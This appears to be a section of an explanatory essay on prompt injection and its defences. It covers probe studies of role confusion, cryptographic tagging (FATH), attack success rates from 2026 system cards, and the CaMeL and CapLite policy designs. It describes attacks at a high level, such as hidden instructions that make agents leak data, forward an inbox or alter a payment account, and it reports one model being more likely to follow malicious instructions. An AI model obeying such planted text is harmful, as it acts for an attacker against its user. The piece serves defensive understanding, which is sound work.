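Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models internally represent the source of a text. They placed identical passages inside tags for five roles, including user, web content and the model's own reasoning. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's internal values. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

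They applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the probe identified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%, compared with 83% without any tags. When the researchers tagged the whole conversation as user text, the probability for reasoning was still 85%, and the probability for user text was only 2%. In three models, text that sounded like a user but carried the tag for outside material registered as user text at 79–88%.

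This confusion also predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

A stronger secret does not solve this problem. *FATH* (2024) describes a system that comes closer to a keyed code, with secret tags computed by a cryptographic function. The model must label its response to the user's instruction with one tag and any other response with another. Ordinary software then checks the tags and passes on only the authorised response. An attacker cannot forge a tag, but the model assigns the tags, so if it mistakes a planted instruction for the user's, it will put the authorised tag on the wrong response.

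A radio can discard everything that does not match the code, because all of it is interference. But a model that summarises an email has to process the unmarked text, including any hostile sentence in it. Marking can indicate how the model should treat that sentence but cannot remove it.

### Developers' tests in 2026

Recent models resist prompt injection better than earlier ones, but attackers' success rates depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Attacks never succeeded in a coding test. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With additional safeguards, 57.1% had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

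If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would have reached 79% after only eight attempts. Some test cases must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, so the average success rate for one attempt is a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the operator, and on 3.77% of attacks that hid instructions in outside material. At the second rate, a hidden message read by 1,000 agents would succeed about 38 times. These results come from test environments, and real attacks may succeed more or less often.

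OpenAI describes its newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as the company's most robust so far on an external test of hidden instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, although it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

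Open models have improved too. *RAISED* (2026) notes that Qwen3.8-27B has low attack rates on two standard tests even without an added defence. These results are for whole models, so they do not show how much of the improvement comes from better use of marks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that marking and role training reduce the risk but do not solve the problem in general, and that studies are hard to compare because they use different agents and attacks.

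### Rules enforced outside the model

Other designs use ordinary software to limit the consequences if a model follows a planted instruction. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. The system labels data by origin and checks a policy before each tool call, such as sending an email or making a payment (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025).

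Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email. The program finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. A hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox has no effect because the program contains no such step. An attacker could still change the account number in the email, but the policy can refuse any payment to an account number that came from an email, however convincing the email is. In that respect, the policy is closer to a correlator than any mark inside the prompt is.

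The same policy would block a genuine invoice until the user approved it, so the protection makes the agent less useful. A looser policy would block fewer genuine payments but give an attacker more opportunities. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also notes that some features of Python make it difficult to guarantee how information flows through a program, and suggests using a simpler language designed for security.

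A model has to write the program and can make mistakes. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested 15 open models, most of them small, and found that CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of episodes. Three other systems have the model write security rules or a plan of permitted steps. These rules and plans let attacks through on 11 to 14 of the 15 models, since a wrong rule can fail to stop an attack even when software enforces it perfectly.

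CapLite therefore derives its rules from the tools' descriptions. Before the model sees any outside material, CapLite fixes every action that changes something. It allows such an action only if the user's request states every detail that determines whom or what the action affects, so the agent could not pay the invoice unless the user typed in the account number. CapLite used about 17,100 tokens per episode, which was 18% of CaMeL's total and fewer than an undefended agent used.

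These systems control what an agent does, but not everything it tells the user. If someone asks only for a summary of a web page, there is no payment or email to approve, but planted text can still make the summary false.
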